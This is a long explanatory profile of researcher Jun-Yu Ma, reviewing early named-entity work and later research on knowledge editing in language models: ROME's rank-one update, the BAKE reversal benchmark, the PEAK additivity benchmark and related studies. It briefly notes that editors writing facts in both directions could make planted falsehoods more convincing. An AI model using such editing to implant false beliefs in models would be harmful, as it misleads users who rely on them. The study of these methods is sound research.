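# Jun-Yu Ma and research on editing the knowledge of language models

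## Studies at USTC, first papers on named entities, and what knowledge editing is

Jun-Yu Ma is a natural language processing researcher who trained at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. Since late 2023, Ma has mainly studied knowledge editing, which means changing a chosen fact in a trained language model without retraining it. For example, an edit can make a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in London. Ma and a small group of co-authors have studied whether an edited model can use the new fact in reverse, what the edit damages, and how many edits a model can take and still work.

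The public record on Ma consists of papers, code repositories and one short profile, *Jun-Yu Ma*, on Underline, a site that hosts conference presentations. In the profile's undated biography, Ma writes of being a second-year master's student under Zhen-Hua Ling, with a particular interest in multilinguality and information extraction. The page also lists a paper on knowledge editing from a 2024 conference, but the biography doesn't mention editing, so Ma probably wrote the biography before the site added that talk.

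Ling's group belongs to the National Engineering Research Center of Speech and Language Information Processing at USTC. Jia-Chen Gu, the most important co-author for what follows, co-wrote every editing paper listed on Ma's dblp bibliography page, *Jun-Yu Ma*. According to Gu's personal page, *Jia-Chen Gu (顾佳宸)*, Gu received a doctorate from USTC in 2022, also under Ling, and then became a postdoc at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Two other regular co-authors, Quan Liu and Cong Liu, work at the research arm of iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-technology company. All of Ma's papers listed on dblp up to May 2023 are about extracting names and facts from text, and the first paper on editing follows in October of that year.

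### Finding names in text

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them by type, such as person, place, company or product. A program usually tags each word as the start of a name, the continuation of a name, or neither. Many names are easy to find, but a film title like "On the Beach" is hard because it looks like an ordinary phrase. Names in short search queries are also hard because there is little context.

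SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing, included a task on such cases in 2022. The task had a track for each of 11 languages, one for all the languages together, and one for sentences that mix languages. *USTC-NELSLIP at SemEval-2022 Task 11* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes the USTC entry. Beiduo Chen was the first author and Ma the second. The team built a gazetteer, a dictionary of names and their types, from the free database Wikidata and matched every sentence against it. In the query "where to buy apple iphone 13", "apple" can match either a company or the first word of a product name, so the system needs a way to choose between them.

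Earlier systems ran the dictionary matches through a small network and joined its output to that of a large language model. Chen and colleagues found that the small network learned almost nothing about what the tags mean, because the two networks trained nearly in isolation. To fix this, they first freeze the language model and feed the small network the correct tags instead of dictionary matches, training it until both networks give similar probabilities for each tag. They penalize disagreement between the networks, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) in both directions. Then they switch to the real, noisy dictionary matches and train both networks together, keeping the same penalty.

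The system came first on three tracks (Chinese, Bangla and code-mixed) and second on the other ten. It is hard to say how much the two-stage training contributed, because the entry also used extra training sentences and a weighted vote among many models. The dictionary's coverage doesn't explain the ranking, since it contained only about 20% of the names in the official training and validation data for Bangla, where the team won, and 68% for English, where the team came second.

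The next year's contest replaced the six types of name with 33, including separate types for scientists, clerics and sports managers, for example. In *USTC-NELSLIP at SemEval-2023 Task 2*, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023) adapted the method, this time with Ma as first author. In 2022 the team had matched Wikidata's categories to the contest's labels by hand, but this took too much work with 33 similar labels, so they used the training data instead. For each Wikidata category they counted how many of the names under each label it covered, then added the category to the dictionaries of the two labels it covered best. Coverage across all languages rose from 31.3% to 35.7%. They also penalised disagreement between the networks on the names alone, in addition to disagreement on the whole sentence. The team entered all 13 tracks and won one, Hindi, which was also the language with the best dictionary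 coverage.

Both contest systems need labelled sentences in the language they work on, and most of the world's languages have none. *WIDER & CLOSER* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. The paper, with Ma and Beiduo Chen as equal first authors, appeared at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. It builds on a technique called distillation, in which a "teacher" model trains on labelled English and then assigns tag probabilities to unlabelled text in, say, Arabic, and a "student" model trains to reproduce those probabilities. Previous versions used only the teacher's last layer. Ma and colleagues attached a classifier to each of the top nine layers of a 12-layer multilingual model and trained each of these layers in the student to reproduce the probabilities from the matching layer of the teacher. Their method also pulls the two models' internal representations of sentences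 closer together.

The gains depended a good deal on the language. Scores are F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of true names it finds. On German, Spanish and Dutch, the average rose from 80.7 for the best earlier method to 81.5, with Spanish almost unchanged. On Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, it rose from 58.6 to 64.5, with Arabic gaining ten points. Without the intermediate layers, the second average fell to 59.1, so they seem to account for most of that gain. The researchers call the setting "zero-shot" because training used no labelled data in the target language. However, they tuned settings and chose the final model on a labelled development set in each target language, as earlier work had done, so results might be somewhat worse for a language with no labels at all.

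Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *SHINE*, widened the task from names to relations between them and to the roles that people and things play in events. The method builds on the idea that grammar carries over between languages better than vocabulary does. In a sentence reporting that someone deployed 17,000 U.S. Army soldiers, a program looking for what was deployed might pick out only "U.S. Army". A grammatical tree shows that the whole phrase, including "soldiers", goes with the verb. SHINE feeds this phrase structure into the model along with parts of speech and word-to-word dependencies. Trained in one of English, Chinese or Arabic and tested in another, it averaged 50.3 on relations against 48.4 for the best earlier system, and 49.4 against 47.9 on event roles.

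SHINE's advance in recognizing names is doubtful. Its comparison tables give it 80.7 on the three European languages and 61.3 on Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, slightly or clearly ahead of the other systems listed. But the tables omit the team's distillation method from a few months before, which had scored 81.5 and 64.5 on the same data. SHINE did cover more tasks than the distillation paper, which dealt only with names. A journal version appeared in 2024.

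Very little in this record bears on AI safety. The 2024 version of *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), the paper on reversed facts, includes an impact statement that links editing to fewer hallucinations (fluent output that is false) and to safer AI systems. The statement is general and shared by five authors, so it should not be read as Ma's personal position on AI risk. General web searches for Ma's name found no interview, no talk on AI safety and no signed open letter.

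### What an edit changes

A language model stores what it has learned about the world in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of this knowledge is wrong from the start, and some goes out of date. Retraining would fix both, but it takes far more computation than one changed fact justifies. *Editing Large Language Models*, a conference tutorial by Zhang, Yao and Deng (2023), described knowledge editing as updating such models smoothly to correct their mistakes. One of the three, Ningyu Zhang of Zhejiang University, later became a co-author of Ma's. *KEDAS* (Tang, Yang and Wu, 2025) includes a second condition in its definition, that the model should keep its abilities while its outdated knowledge changes. Much of Ma's work tests whether edited models meet this second condition.

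Researchers who study editing usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object o with a new object o*, such as London. Researchers often prefer false facts like this for experiments, because a model that answers "London" can only have got it from the edit. The format is convenient but narrow. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) objected in *EVERYTHING IS EDITABLE* that a significant portion of real knowledge is in long, messy text that nobody has broken into triples. Ma's benchmarks mostly use triples, so their results apply mainly to short factual statements.

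The crudest way to make the change is to fine-tune the model, that is, to continue ordinary training on the new fact. Learned editors such as MEND train a second, smaller network to turn the training signal from a new fact into a suitable change of weights. Locate-then-edit methods find the weights that hold the fact and change them directly. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT inserts many facts at once across several layers, and AlphaEdit, from 2025, restricts each change to directions meant to leave stored knowledge untouched.

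Other methods leave the original weights unchanged. IKE adds the new fact and some worked examples to the prompt, and the model answers accordingly as long as that text remains there. GRACE and WISE keep the edits in an added memory. Xu and colleagues therefore sort methods by whether they modify the model's parameters or preserve them.

### ROME's update, step by step

Locate-then-edit methods assume that a language model stores facts in its feed-forward networks. A typical model is a stack of layers, each containing one of these networks, which processes each word position separately. The first half of the network turns its input into a vector k, the key. The second half is a matrix W that turns the key into another vector, the value v = Wk, which the layer adds to its running representation of the text. The methods treat W as a lookup table. When the model has just processed "Eiffel Tower",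 for example, the key encodes the subject and the value carries facts about it, including that it is in Paris.

Meng and colleagues looked for the right layer by causal tracing. They scrambled the model's representation of the subject, so that it lost the answer, and then restored its internal states one at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back. The feed-forward networks of the middle layers, at the last word of the subject, stood out. ROME edits one of those. It computes the subject's key k by averaging over several contexts, and it searches by gradient descent for a value v that would make the model say "London". What remains is to alter W so that k leads to v, while other keys lead as nearly as possible where they led before. The solution is

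Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C is estimated from the keys that ordinary text produces and describes the directions those keys tend to point in. The vector v − Wk is the gap between the value v that ROME is meant to store and the value the old matrix gives. The denominator is a single number that scales the correction to close this gap exactly: Ŵk = Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. Since Λ is a column and (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a row, their product is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name, Rank-One Model Editing.

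A 2×2 example shows the side effects. Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), let the key be k = (1, 1), and let C be the identity matrix, so C⁻¹k = k. The old matrix gives Wk = (2, 1). Suppose the output for the new fact should be v = (4, 1). The gap is (2, 0) and the denominator is kᵀk = 2, so Λ = (1, 0). The correction Λkᵀ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the edited matrix Ŵ has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 1). It maps k to (4, 1), as required.

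Take two other keys, standing for two other subjects. The key (1, −1) is at right angles to k, and both the old and new matrices send it to (2, −1). The key (1, 0) overlaps with k, and its value moves from (2, 0) to (3, 0), although the edit was not meant to change it. In general, the edit shifts this matrix's value for any other key x by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀx, so the value stays the same only when that number is zero.

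ROME uses the matrix C to control which keys the edit affects most. Suppose ordinary text produces keys mostly along the first axis, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25, and Λ = (1.6, 0). The edited matrix now has the rows (2.4, 1.6) and (0, 1), and it still sends k to (4, 1). The output for the common key (1, 0) moves only from (2, 0) to (2.4, 0), whereas with the identity matrix it moved to (3, 0). The output for the rarer key (0, 1) moves further than before, from (0, 1) to (1.6, 1) instead of (1, 1). ROME therefore disturbs the directions that text uses often less, and the others more. Real models have far more dimensions, which makes it easier to avoid disturbing other keys, but keys for related subjects can still overlap. In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 that appears in many of these experiments, the matrix has 1,600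 rows and 6,400 columns.

### The three standard tests

Researchers judge an edit by three scores, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with the Eiffel Tower. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the new object becomes the model's most probable answer to the editing prompt, "Eiffel Tower is located in". Generalization is the same share for reworded prompts, such as "What is the location of the Eiffel Tower?" Locality is the share of questions about facts the edit should not have changed on which the model keeps its original answer. For example, the edited model should still answer "Paris" when asked where the Louvre is.

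High efficacy is easy to get, but locality depends heavily on which facts the testers check. On one of the datasets that Xu and colleagues built, ROME on GPT-2 XL scored 98.0% for efficacy, 91.7% for generalization and 52.0% for locality. *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024), which Ma wrote with Ling, Zhang and Gu, reports 99.3%, 94.1% and 90.6% for the same method and model on a different dataset. The first two scores are similar, but locality differs by almost 39 points, probably because of how the questions were chosen. Xu and colleagues drew theirs from facts that share the edited fact's original object. For example, they would test an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris with other questions whose answer is Paris, and those are close to the edit. A locality score from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how the same method would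 do on another.

The tests also all run from subject to object. The editing prompt and its rewordings name the subject and leave the model to fill in the object. A model can pass them all without being tested in reverse, for example by being asked which tower stands in London.

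## 2023 to 2026: does an edited fact also hold in reverse?

In September 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they named the reversal curse. A language model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer with A when asked about B. For example, a model may learn that Alice's husband is Bob and still be unable to name Bob's wife. A month later, Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* whether the same failure affects edited facts.

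Ma and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes the end of "Paris is the capital of" from France to England. The usual tests of the new fact all start from Paris, but they also ask the edited model for the capital of England. The model should answer Paris if the new fact works in both directions, but it will still answer London if the fact works only in the direction of the edit.

Other researchers had already noticed that edits fail in reverse. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) credit this observation to Jacques Thibodeau's 2022 Alignment Forum post about ROME and a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues. Ma and colleagues added a large benchmark that measures the failure across editing methods and models.

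### How BAKE tests the reverse direction

The benchmark, BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing), has two parts because some relations can't be reversed into a usable question. "The capital of England is" has one right answer, but "Who was born in Paris?" has many, so an edit that changes a person's birthplace to Paris doesn't make that person the answer.

The first part, BAKE-Q&J, therefore contains relations in which each object normally belongs to one subject. It has 4,694 edits over 25 relations and tests each edit with an open question and a yes/no judgment. The second part, BAKE-J, contains relations in which many subjects can share an object. It has 3,184 edits over 20 relations and uses only judgments. The judgment for the Paris edit is "Whether the capital of England is Paris?", and the right answer after the edit is yes.

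All the edits are false, and Ma and colleagues kept only those that contradict the unedited model's answers. For the Paris edit, the model had to rank London above Paris as the capital of England before the edit. Every unedited model therefore scores exactly 0% in reverse. Because of the filter, the new answer to a reverse question also always competes with an old answer that the model has learned.

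The 2023 and 2024 versions of the paper used lenient scoring. An edited model passed a reverse question if it gave Paris a higher probability than London, even if a third answer was more probable than both. It passed a judgment if "yes" was more probable than "no".

Ma and colleagues tested five editors on four models, including LLaMA-2 (7B). After ROME edited LLaMA-2, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on 99.70% of the editing prompts, but it passed only 0.26% of the reverse questions and 40.78% of the reverse judgments.

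The edit also barely changed the model's probabilities in reverse. In the direction of the edit, the new answer ended up an average of 96 percentage points ahead of the old one. On the reverse questions, the old answer led by 34.0 points before the edit and by 33.9 points after it.

The 40.78% on judgments is weaker evidence than it looks that the edit works in reverse. Before the edit, the model scored "no" above "yes" on every item, but only by about 0.3 points on average, so a slight shift was enough to change the answer. The judgment also contains the word "Paris", and ROME's change takes effect where the model processes that word, so a "yes" may come from the forward edit alone.

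A high score on the reverse questions can also be a sign that editing damaged the model. KN, one of the five editors, looks for individual neurons that express a fact and changes the weights attached to them. On GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, KN had by far the best score on reverse questions, at 41.08%. But the new object scored higher than the old one on only 38.99% of its editing prompts. The old answer's average lead on reverse questions fell from 19.6 points to 3.4, so KN probably disturbed the model until neither answer had a clear lead.

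### BIRD, an attempted remedy

Ma and colleagues also proposed a method meant to fix the problem, BIRD (Bidirectionally Inversible Relationship moDeling). It builds on a property of word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in some older language systems. Subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris gives roughly the same result as subtracting the vector for England from the vector for London, so the difference can represent the relationship "the capital of".

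BIRD assumes that the internal representations of a large language model behave in the same way:

R(object) ≈ R(subject) + R(relation).

If this were true, reversing a fact would only take a subtraction, since R(subject) ≈ R(object) − R(relation). BIRD adds four objectives to ROME's search for the value v. The first is to minimize

L₁(z) = the average over several contexts of ‖R(s) + R(r) − R(o*)‖,

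where z is a candidate for v, and R(s) is the subject's representation with z in place. A small L₁ means that the subject plus the relation lands close to the new object. Ma and colleagues designed the four objectives together to tie subject and object in both directions.

The gains were small. On LLaMA-2, the judgment score rose from 40.78% with ROME to 42.72% with BIRD, and the reverse-question score rose from 0.26% to 0.28%. Across the four models and both parts of BAKE, judgment scores improved by 1.1 to 3.1 points, while reverse-question scores fell slightly on two of the models. The paper's overall score makes the failure on reverse questions hard to see, because it averages the question and judgment scores before combining them with the three standard tests. On LLaMA-2, ROME scored 47.39 overall and BIRD scored 48.40, although both failed almost every reverse question.

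BIRD's starting assumption may be part of the reason. If "born in" were one fixed shift, everyone born in Paris would need nearly the same representation. Kim and colleagues looked for fixed shifts in small models they had trained, and found that such shifts fit only the relation between husband and wife. But they also cite work by Merullo and colleagues showing that pretrained language models do use such shifts, so the assumption may hold for some facts in larger models.

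### The 2026 version

Ma and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 16 October 2023 and a revision on 12 October 2024. The third version appeared in 2026 in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* under a new title, *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*. Hao-Xiang Xu joined Ma as equal first author, and the measure previously called reversibility was renamed "reverse generalization".

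The main text no longer presents BIRD. The appendix still gives its running time on LLaMA-2, about eight hours for 1,000 edits compared with six for ROME, but no results for it. Xu and colleagues instead expanded the evaluation. They dropped KN and added newer models, a set of 902 edits to concepts, and five editors: AlphaEdit, GRACE, WISE, IKE and RECT, which limits how much an edit changes the weights. The scoring is also stricter, since the right answer now has to be the model's top output.

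Their results for LLaMA-2 (7B) on BAKE-Q&J, in percent, are as follows.

| Editor | Editing prompt | Reverse questions | Reverse judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.85 | 0.27 | 8.11 |
| MEND | 90.76 | 0.52 | 10.22 |
| MEMIT | 99.71 | 0.17 | 29.85 |
| ROME | 99.39 | 0.32 | 41.06 |
| RECT | 98.43 | 0.98 | 37.44 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.11 | 0.81 | 37.55 |
| GRACE | 98.05 | 2.54 | 41.88 |
| WISE | 99.71 | 3.12 | 43.87 |
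| IKE | 96.34 | 45.79 | 76.45 |

ROME's figures are almost the same as before, and its score on reverse questions is slightly higher. Stricter scoring alone can't raise a score, because any answer that is the top output also ranks above the old answer. Something else in the experiments must have changed, though the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

Newer models and editors didn't solve the problem. On LLaMA-3 (8B), AlphaEdit scored 98.45% on the editing prompts but 0.88% on the reverse questions. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, scored 51.78% on the reverse questions.

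Xu and colleagues therefore see promise in combining context with other forms of editing. Context alone is temporary and has room for only a limited number of facts, and the added text may lead the model to make things up.

### Do edited models memorize without understanding?

Ma and colleagues concluded from the early results that editing methods are "far from fully understanding the injected knowledge" and simply memorize it. The results clearly show that edits to the weights work in only one direction. They are weaker evidence of a lack of understanding, since a more mechanical explanation exists, at least for ROME.

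ROME stores the new fact under the key k for "Paris". The question "The capital of England is" doesn't contain that word, so the model looks up other keys, including one for England. For any key x, the share of ROME's correction that takes effect is

(C⁻¹k)ᵀx / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk.

This share is 1 for the key for Paris. For other subjects, including England, it should be close to zero, or the edit would do badly on locality. A ROME edit that affected only the key for Paris would leave the answer to the reverse question unchanged. To make the fact work in reverse, the method would need a second change, stored under England.

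There is also evidence that an edited model can do more with a new fact than repeat it. For GPT-J edited with ROME, Ma and colleagues cite a published score of 46.49% on "portability", a test whose questions combine the new fact with another one. After the Paris edit, such a question might be which currency people use in the country whose capital is Paris. The same editor and model scored 2.80% on BAKE's reverse questions. The two figures come from different datasets, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the main problem is the direction of the question. Xu and colleagues likewise write in the 2026 appendix that success at chaining facts doesn't imply success at reversing one.

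IKE's results don't settle whether edited models understand the new fact either. When the prompt contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of England", the model can find the answer by reading it, and Berglund and colleagues had already noted that models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt. IKE's success does show that a model can work out the reverse relation from a fact in the prompt, and that it will sometimes give the new answer instead of the one it learned in training. It doesn't show that the model has learned the new fact, because the edit doesn't last after the prompt is removed.

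The gap between questions and judgments may have a similar cause. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, which suggests that the reversal curse may come from trouble retrieving facts rather than storing them. Models that fail to produce an answer in reverse can still pick it from a list of choices. In BAKE, a judgment gives the model both names, while an open question gives it only one.

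### What should a false edit imply?

BAKE also assumes that each reverse question has a correct answer after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, doubt that this is always clear. They compare editing to belief revision, the part of philosophy that studies how a rational person should change their beliefs in response to new information. One of the twelve open problems they list is that some edits have many unknown consequences. For example, if Paris becomes the capital of England, it isn't obvious what the capital of France is, or what happened to London.

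This matters more for some of BAKE's edits than for others. England normally has one capital, so it is reasonable to expect Paris to replace London. But another edit changes the capital of the West Midlands, an English county, from Birmingham to Yates Center, a small Kansas town that is the seat of Woodson County. After this edit, the correct completion of "Yates Center is the capital of" in BAKE is "the West Midlands". A model could still answer "Woodson County" without contradicting the edit, because a town can be the seat of more than one area.

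Unclear edits can't explain most of the failure, though. On the same edits and questions, LLaMA-2 gives the expected answer 46% of the time with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, and 0.3% of the time with ROME. A score of 100% might not be the right target for BAKE, but editors that change the weights score so far below IKE that this hardly affects the comparison.

According to Kim and colleagues, Hase and colleagues also see logical consistency as a core requirement of editing, and found that current methods often don't achieve it. Hase's group therefore agrees with Ma's that a good edit should extend to its logical consequences, but disputes the idea that researchers already know those consequences for any edit they choose.

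### Models in which an edit spreads

In a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, Kim and colleagues studied whether the failure depends on the model as well as on the editor. They invented 1,000 families of ten people each and wrote facts about them using eight relations, such as husband, mother and son. For half of the families, they left out every fact about who someone's father or mother was. A model could work out the missing facts from the others, for example from who a woman's husband is and who his son is.

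They trained 27 small models from scratch on these facts. All of them memorized the training data perfectly, but they differed in how well they inferred the missing facts. The main cause of this difference was weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero and so makes pure memorization harder. Models trained with little weight decay consistently failed, while some of those trained with more still failed and others got nearly everything right.

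The successful models had what Kim and colleagues call a bilinear structure. In such a structure, each person has a vector and each relation has a matrix M. The number sᵀMo is high when the relation holds between subject s and object o. Swapping the two people gives

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs,

so the transpose Mᵀ (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) represents the reverse relation. In one successful model, this structure predicted the right person with over 95% accuracy in the middle layers, where guessing within the right family would give about 33%. The transposed matrix for "husband" also worked for "wife".

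Kim and colleagues then gave women in these families new husbands, making 50 edits in each model they tested by plain fine-tuning of a single layer. Nearly every edit succeeded directly, whether or not the model had the bilinear structure. But only the models with the structure usually also changed the related facts, such as who the new husband's wife was and who the children's father was. How clearly a model had the structure accounted for about 94% of the variation in how well edits spread.

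This is good evidence that a simple editor can produce consistent changes if the model stores facts in a suitable way. But the models were small, with about 206 million weights, and their training data was unusually tidy. Kim and colleagues say they haven't shown that large pretrained models have this structure. For a model like LLaMA-3, the result may explain why edits fail in reverse, but it doesn't provide a way to fix them.

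### Writing the reverse fact explicitly

Ma's group tested models that predict text from left to right. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) used BAKE on masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. Such a model can predict a subject from an object as naturally as an object from a subject, so one might expect an edited fact to hold in reverse.

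An edited fact doesn't also hold in reverse. LLaDA-8B preferred BAKE's intended answer on 22.35% of reverse questions before any edit and on 22.52% after an ordinary edit in the forward direction. For Dream-7B, the figure went from 20.26% to 20.13%. LLaDA-8B's figure before editing wasn't zero, as it was in Ma's tests, probably because nobody had filtered the facts against this model.

Guo and colleagues then wrote each fact into the model twice, once under the subject and once under the new object. They also fitted each change to several versions of the sentence with different words hidden, so that the edit would hold across different wordings. With both steps, accuracy on reverse questions rose to 63.24% on LLaDA-8B and 83.57% on Dream-7B, and about 98% of the editing prompts still produced the new answer. Much of the gain came from the second write, which on its own brought the two models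 to 42.03% and 72.97%.

They also measured how much of the edit took effect on each kind of question in LLaDA-8B, using essentially the same fraction as above for ROME. On reverse questions, it was 0.08 with a forward edit, 0.56 with the second write and 0.61 with the full method. On questions about other subjects, it was 0.03. These measurements fit the mechanical explanation of the failure, in which the reverse question doesn't reach the place where the editor stored the fact.

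The improvement is useful, but the editor supplied both facts, so the model didn't infer the reverse one from the forward one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, a 2026 paper on ordinary training, similarly found that models learned to answer in reverse only when their training explicitly had them predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. An editor that writes both directions could also make planted falsehoods more convincing, and Xu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues warn about this kind of misuse.

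## 2024: what an edit does to nearby facts and general abilities

BAKE tests whether an edit changes everything it should. In January 2024, Ma's group posted two papers on the opposite problem, edits that also change things that should stay the same. Ma was first author of the paper on facts close to the edited one and a co-author of the paper on general abilities, such as reasoning and summarizing.

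### Adding one more right answer

Most editing benchmarks test edits that replace one answer with another. But many questions have several right answers, and an update may need to add one while keeping the rest. For example, when Beijing hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics, China joined a list of host countries that already included France and South Korea. *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* studies this kind of edit, which turns (s, r, {o₁, …, o_N}) into (s, r, {o₁, …, o_N, o*}). Such an edit can make the model lose some of the original answers or start to favour wrong ones.

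Ma's team built a benchmark for this called PEAK (Perturbation Evaluation of Appending Knowledge). One part, PEAK-CF, has 1,962 false additions. The other, PEAK-T, has 993 real changes from after 2021, which the two older models in the tests couldn't have learned in training. Each question has about ten right answers and twenty wrong ones. "Hard" wrong answers, such as Shanghai and Hong Kong for the Winter Olympics question, are directly linked to the new answer in a database of facts. "Random" ones, such as Fiji and Uruguay, have no direct link to it.

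The hard list for this question also contains Japan and Russia, although both countries have hosted the Winter Olympics. PEAK therefore counts some right answers as wrong, which makes its hard scores somewhat less reliable.

### Measuring additivity

The team calls a model's ability to take in a new answer without disturbing the others "additivity". They filtered the answers so that, before the edit, every right answer is more probable than every wrong one. Let P be a probability before the edit and P* the probability after it. The ranking forgetting factor (RFF) is roughly the share of original answers that have fallen below the most probable wrong answer:

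RFF = Σ σ(P*(oᵢ)) over the original answers that have fallen below it / Σ σ(P*(oᵢ)) over all original answers.

The sigmoid function σ gives more weight to more probable answers. The effect is small, because for numbers between 0 and 1 it only ranges from 0.5 to 0.73. The team combines RFF with the correct probability change (CPC), the total probability of the original answers after the edit divided by their total before it:

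AFF = 1 − (1 − RFF) × min(1, CPC).

AFF, the additive forgetting factor, runs from 0 (no harm) to 1. A matching measure, the additive noising factor (ANF), covers wrong answers:

ANF = 1 − (1 − RNF) × min(1, 1/FPC).

Here RNF is the weighted share of wrong answers that are now more probable than the least probable original answer, and FPC is the change in the wrong answers' total probability. Made-up probabilities for the Olympics question illustrate both measures.

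| Answer | Before adding China | After |
|---|---|---|
| France (right) | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| United States (right) | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| South Korea (right) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Shanghai (wrong) | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Hong Kong (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.04 |

South Korea has fallen below Shanghai, so RFF is about 0.33. The right answers' total has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30, so CPC is 0.6 and AFF is 1 − 0.67 × 0.6, or about 0.60. One of the two wrong answers now ranks above South Korea, so RNF is about 0.5. The wrong answers' total has doubled, so ANF is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75.

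AFF can be high even if the model has forgotten nothing. The probabilities of all answers add up to at most one, and ROME's objective is to make the new answer as probable as possible. If the probability of China rose to 0.90, those of the three original hosts could total at most 0.10, and AFF would be at least 0.8 even if the hosts still ranked above every wrong answer. A high AFF may therefore partly reflect overconfidence in the new answer. Overconfidence can't explain a rise in the probabilities of the wrong answers, since it would lower those too.

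### What the edits disturbed

The team tested five editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and two sizes of LLaMA-2. The table gives the results, in percent, for LLaMA-2 (7B) on PEAK-CF with hard wrong answers. The columns marked "with APP" give the results with the team's remedy. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the least probable original one.

| Editor | Edit succeeded | Locality | AFF | AFF with APP | ANF | ANF with APP |
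|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.27 | 68.48 | 74.51 | 68.44 | 60.62 | 49.62 |
| KN | 46.67 | 66.16 | 45.63 | – | 40.51 | – |
| MEND | 95.22 | 47.47 | 35.39 | 32.55 | 33.51 | 29.73 |
| MEMIT | 99.95 | 92.12 | 94.26 | 38.83 | 84.14 | 17.41 |
| ROME | 99.69 | 94.40 | 93.05 | 43.11 | 82.47 | 20.14 |

ROME and MEMIT score very well on the standard tests but do worst on additivity. This is probably because ROME's correction leaves other subjects, which the locality questions cover, mostly unchanged, but alters other facts about the same subject. The model looks up the old host countries with nearly the same key as the new one, so the correction applies to them almost in full.

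MEND disturbed the neighbouring answers least, but its locality score shows that it did a lot of damage elsewhere. A larger model didn't help. On LLaMA-2 (13B), ROME's AFF was 93.09% and its ANF 84.93%.

Edits that reflected real changes did less harm than false ones. With ROME on GPT-J, AFF was 60.48% and ANF was 38.66% on PEAK-T. ANF was only 4.02% with random wrong answers, so the wrong answers that became more likely were mostly related to the new answer.

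### APP, a partial remedy

The remedy, APP (Appending via Preservation and Prevention), adds three penalties to the objective that an editor already minimizes. With P′ for probabilities while the edit is in progress, they are

L₁ = the average over all pairs of max(0, M − log P′(right) + log P′(wrong)),

L₂ = the average over right answers of max(0, log P(right) − log P′(right)),

L₃ = the average over wrong answers of max(0, log P′(wrong) − log P(wrong)).

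L₁ penalizes too small a margin between right and wrong answers. The team set the margin, M, to 2, so this penalty disappears only when each right answer is at least e² (about 7.4) times as probable as each wrong one. L₂ penalizes any fall in a right answer's probability, and L₃ penalizes any rise in a wrong one's. In ROME, the three penalties affect the search for the value v but not the formula for changing the matrix. Removing L₁ weakened APP the most.

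APP greatly reduced the damage from ROME and MEMIT, with small losses elsewhere. For example, ROME's generalization score on LLaMA-2 (7B) fell from 97.74% to 94.24%. But an AFF of around 40% is still high, and the team called the results far from satisfactory. APP also did little for MEND, and made it slightly worse on GPT-J.

The comparison favours APP, because it uses the same lists of right and hard wrong answers that later appear in the test. The team partly tested this by giving ROME all the right answers as editing targets. ROME's AFF then fell to 50.27%, close to the 43.11% with APP, so most of that gain comes from having the list of right answers. ANF fell only to 64.91%, compared with 20.14% with APP. APP also cut ROME's ANF on random wrong answers, which it hadn't used, from 52.25% to 13.74%, so the penalties do more than suppress particular test answers. However, APP needs someone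 to supply lists of answers for every edit.

### Several edits to one subject

The same weakness appears when a user edits several facts about one subject, such as a player's team and nationality. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 22,064 edits, averaging 4.9 per subject. CounterFact, a widely used older dataset, averages only 1.1, so tests on it rarely reveal the problem.

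Duan and colleagues tried six editors on three models and compared edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects. ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT) did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The first edit's score also fell sharply if the last edit concerned the same subject, so later edits were damaging earlier ones.

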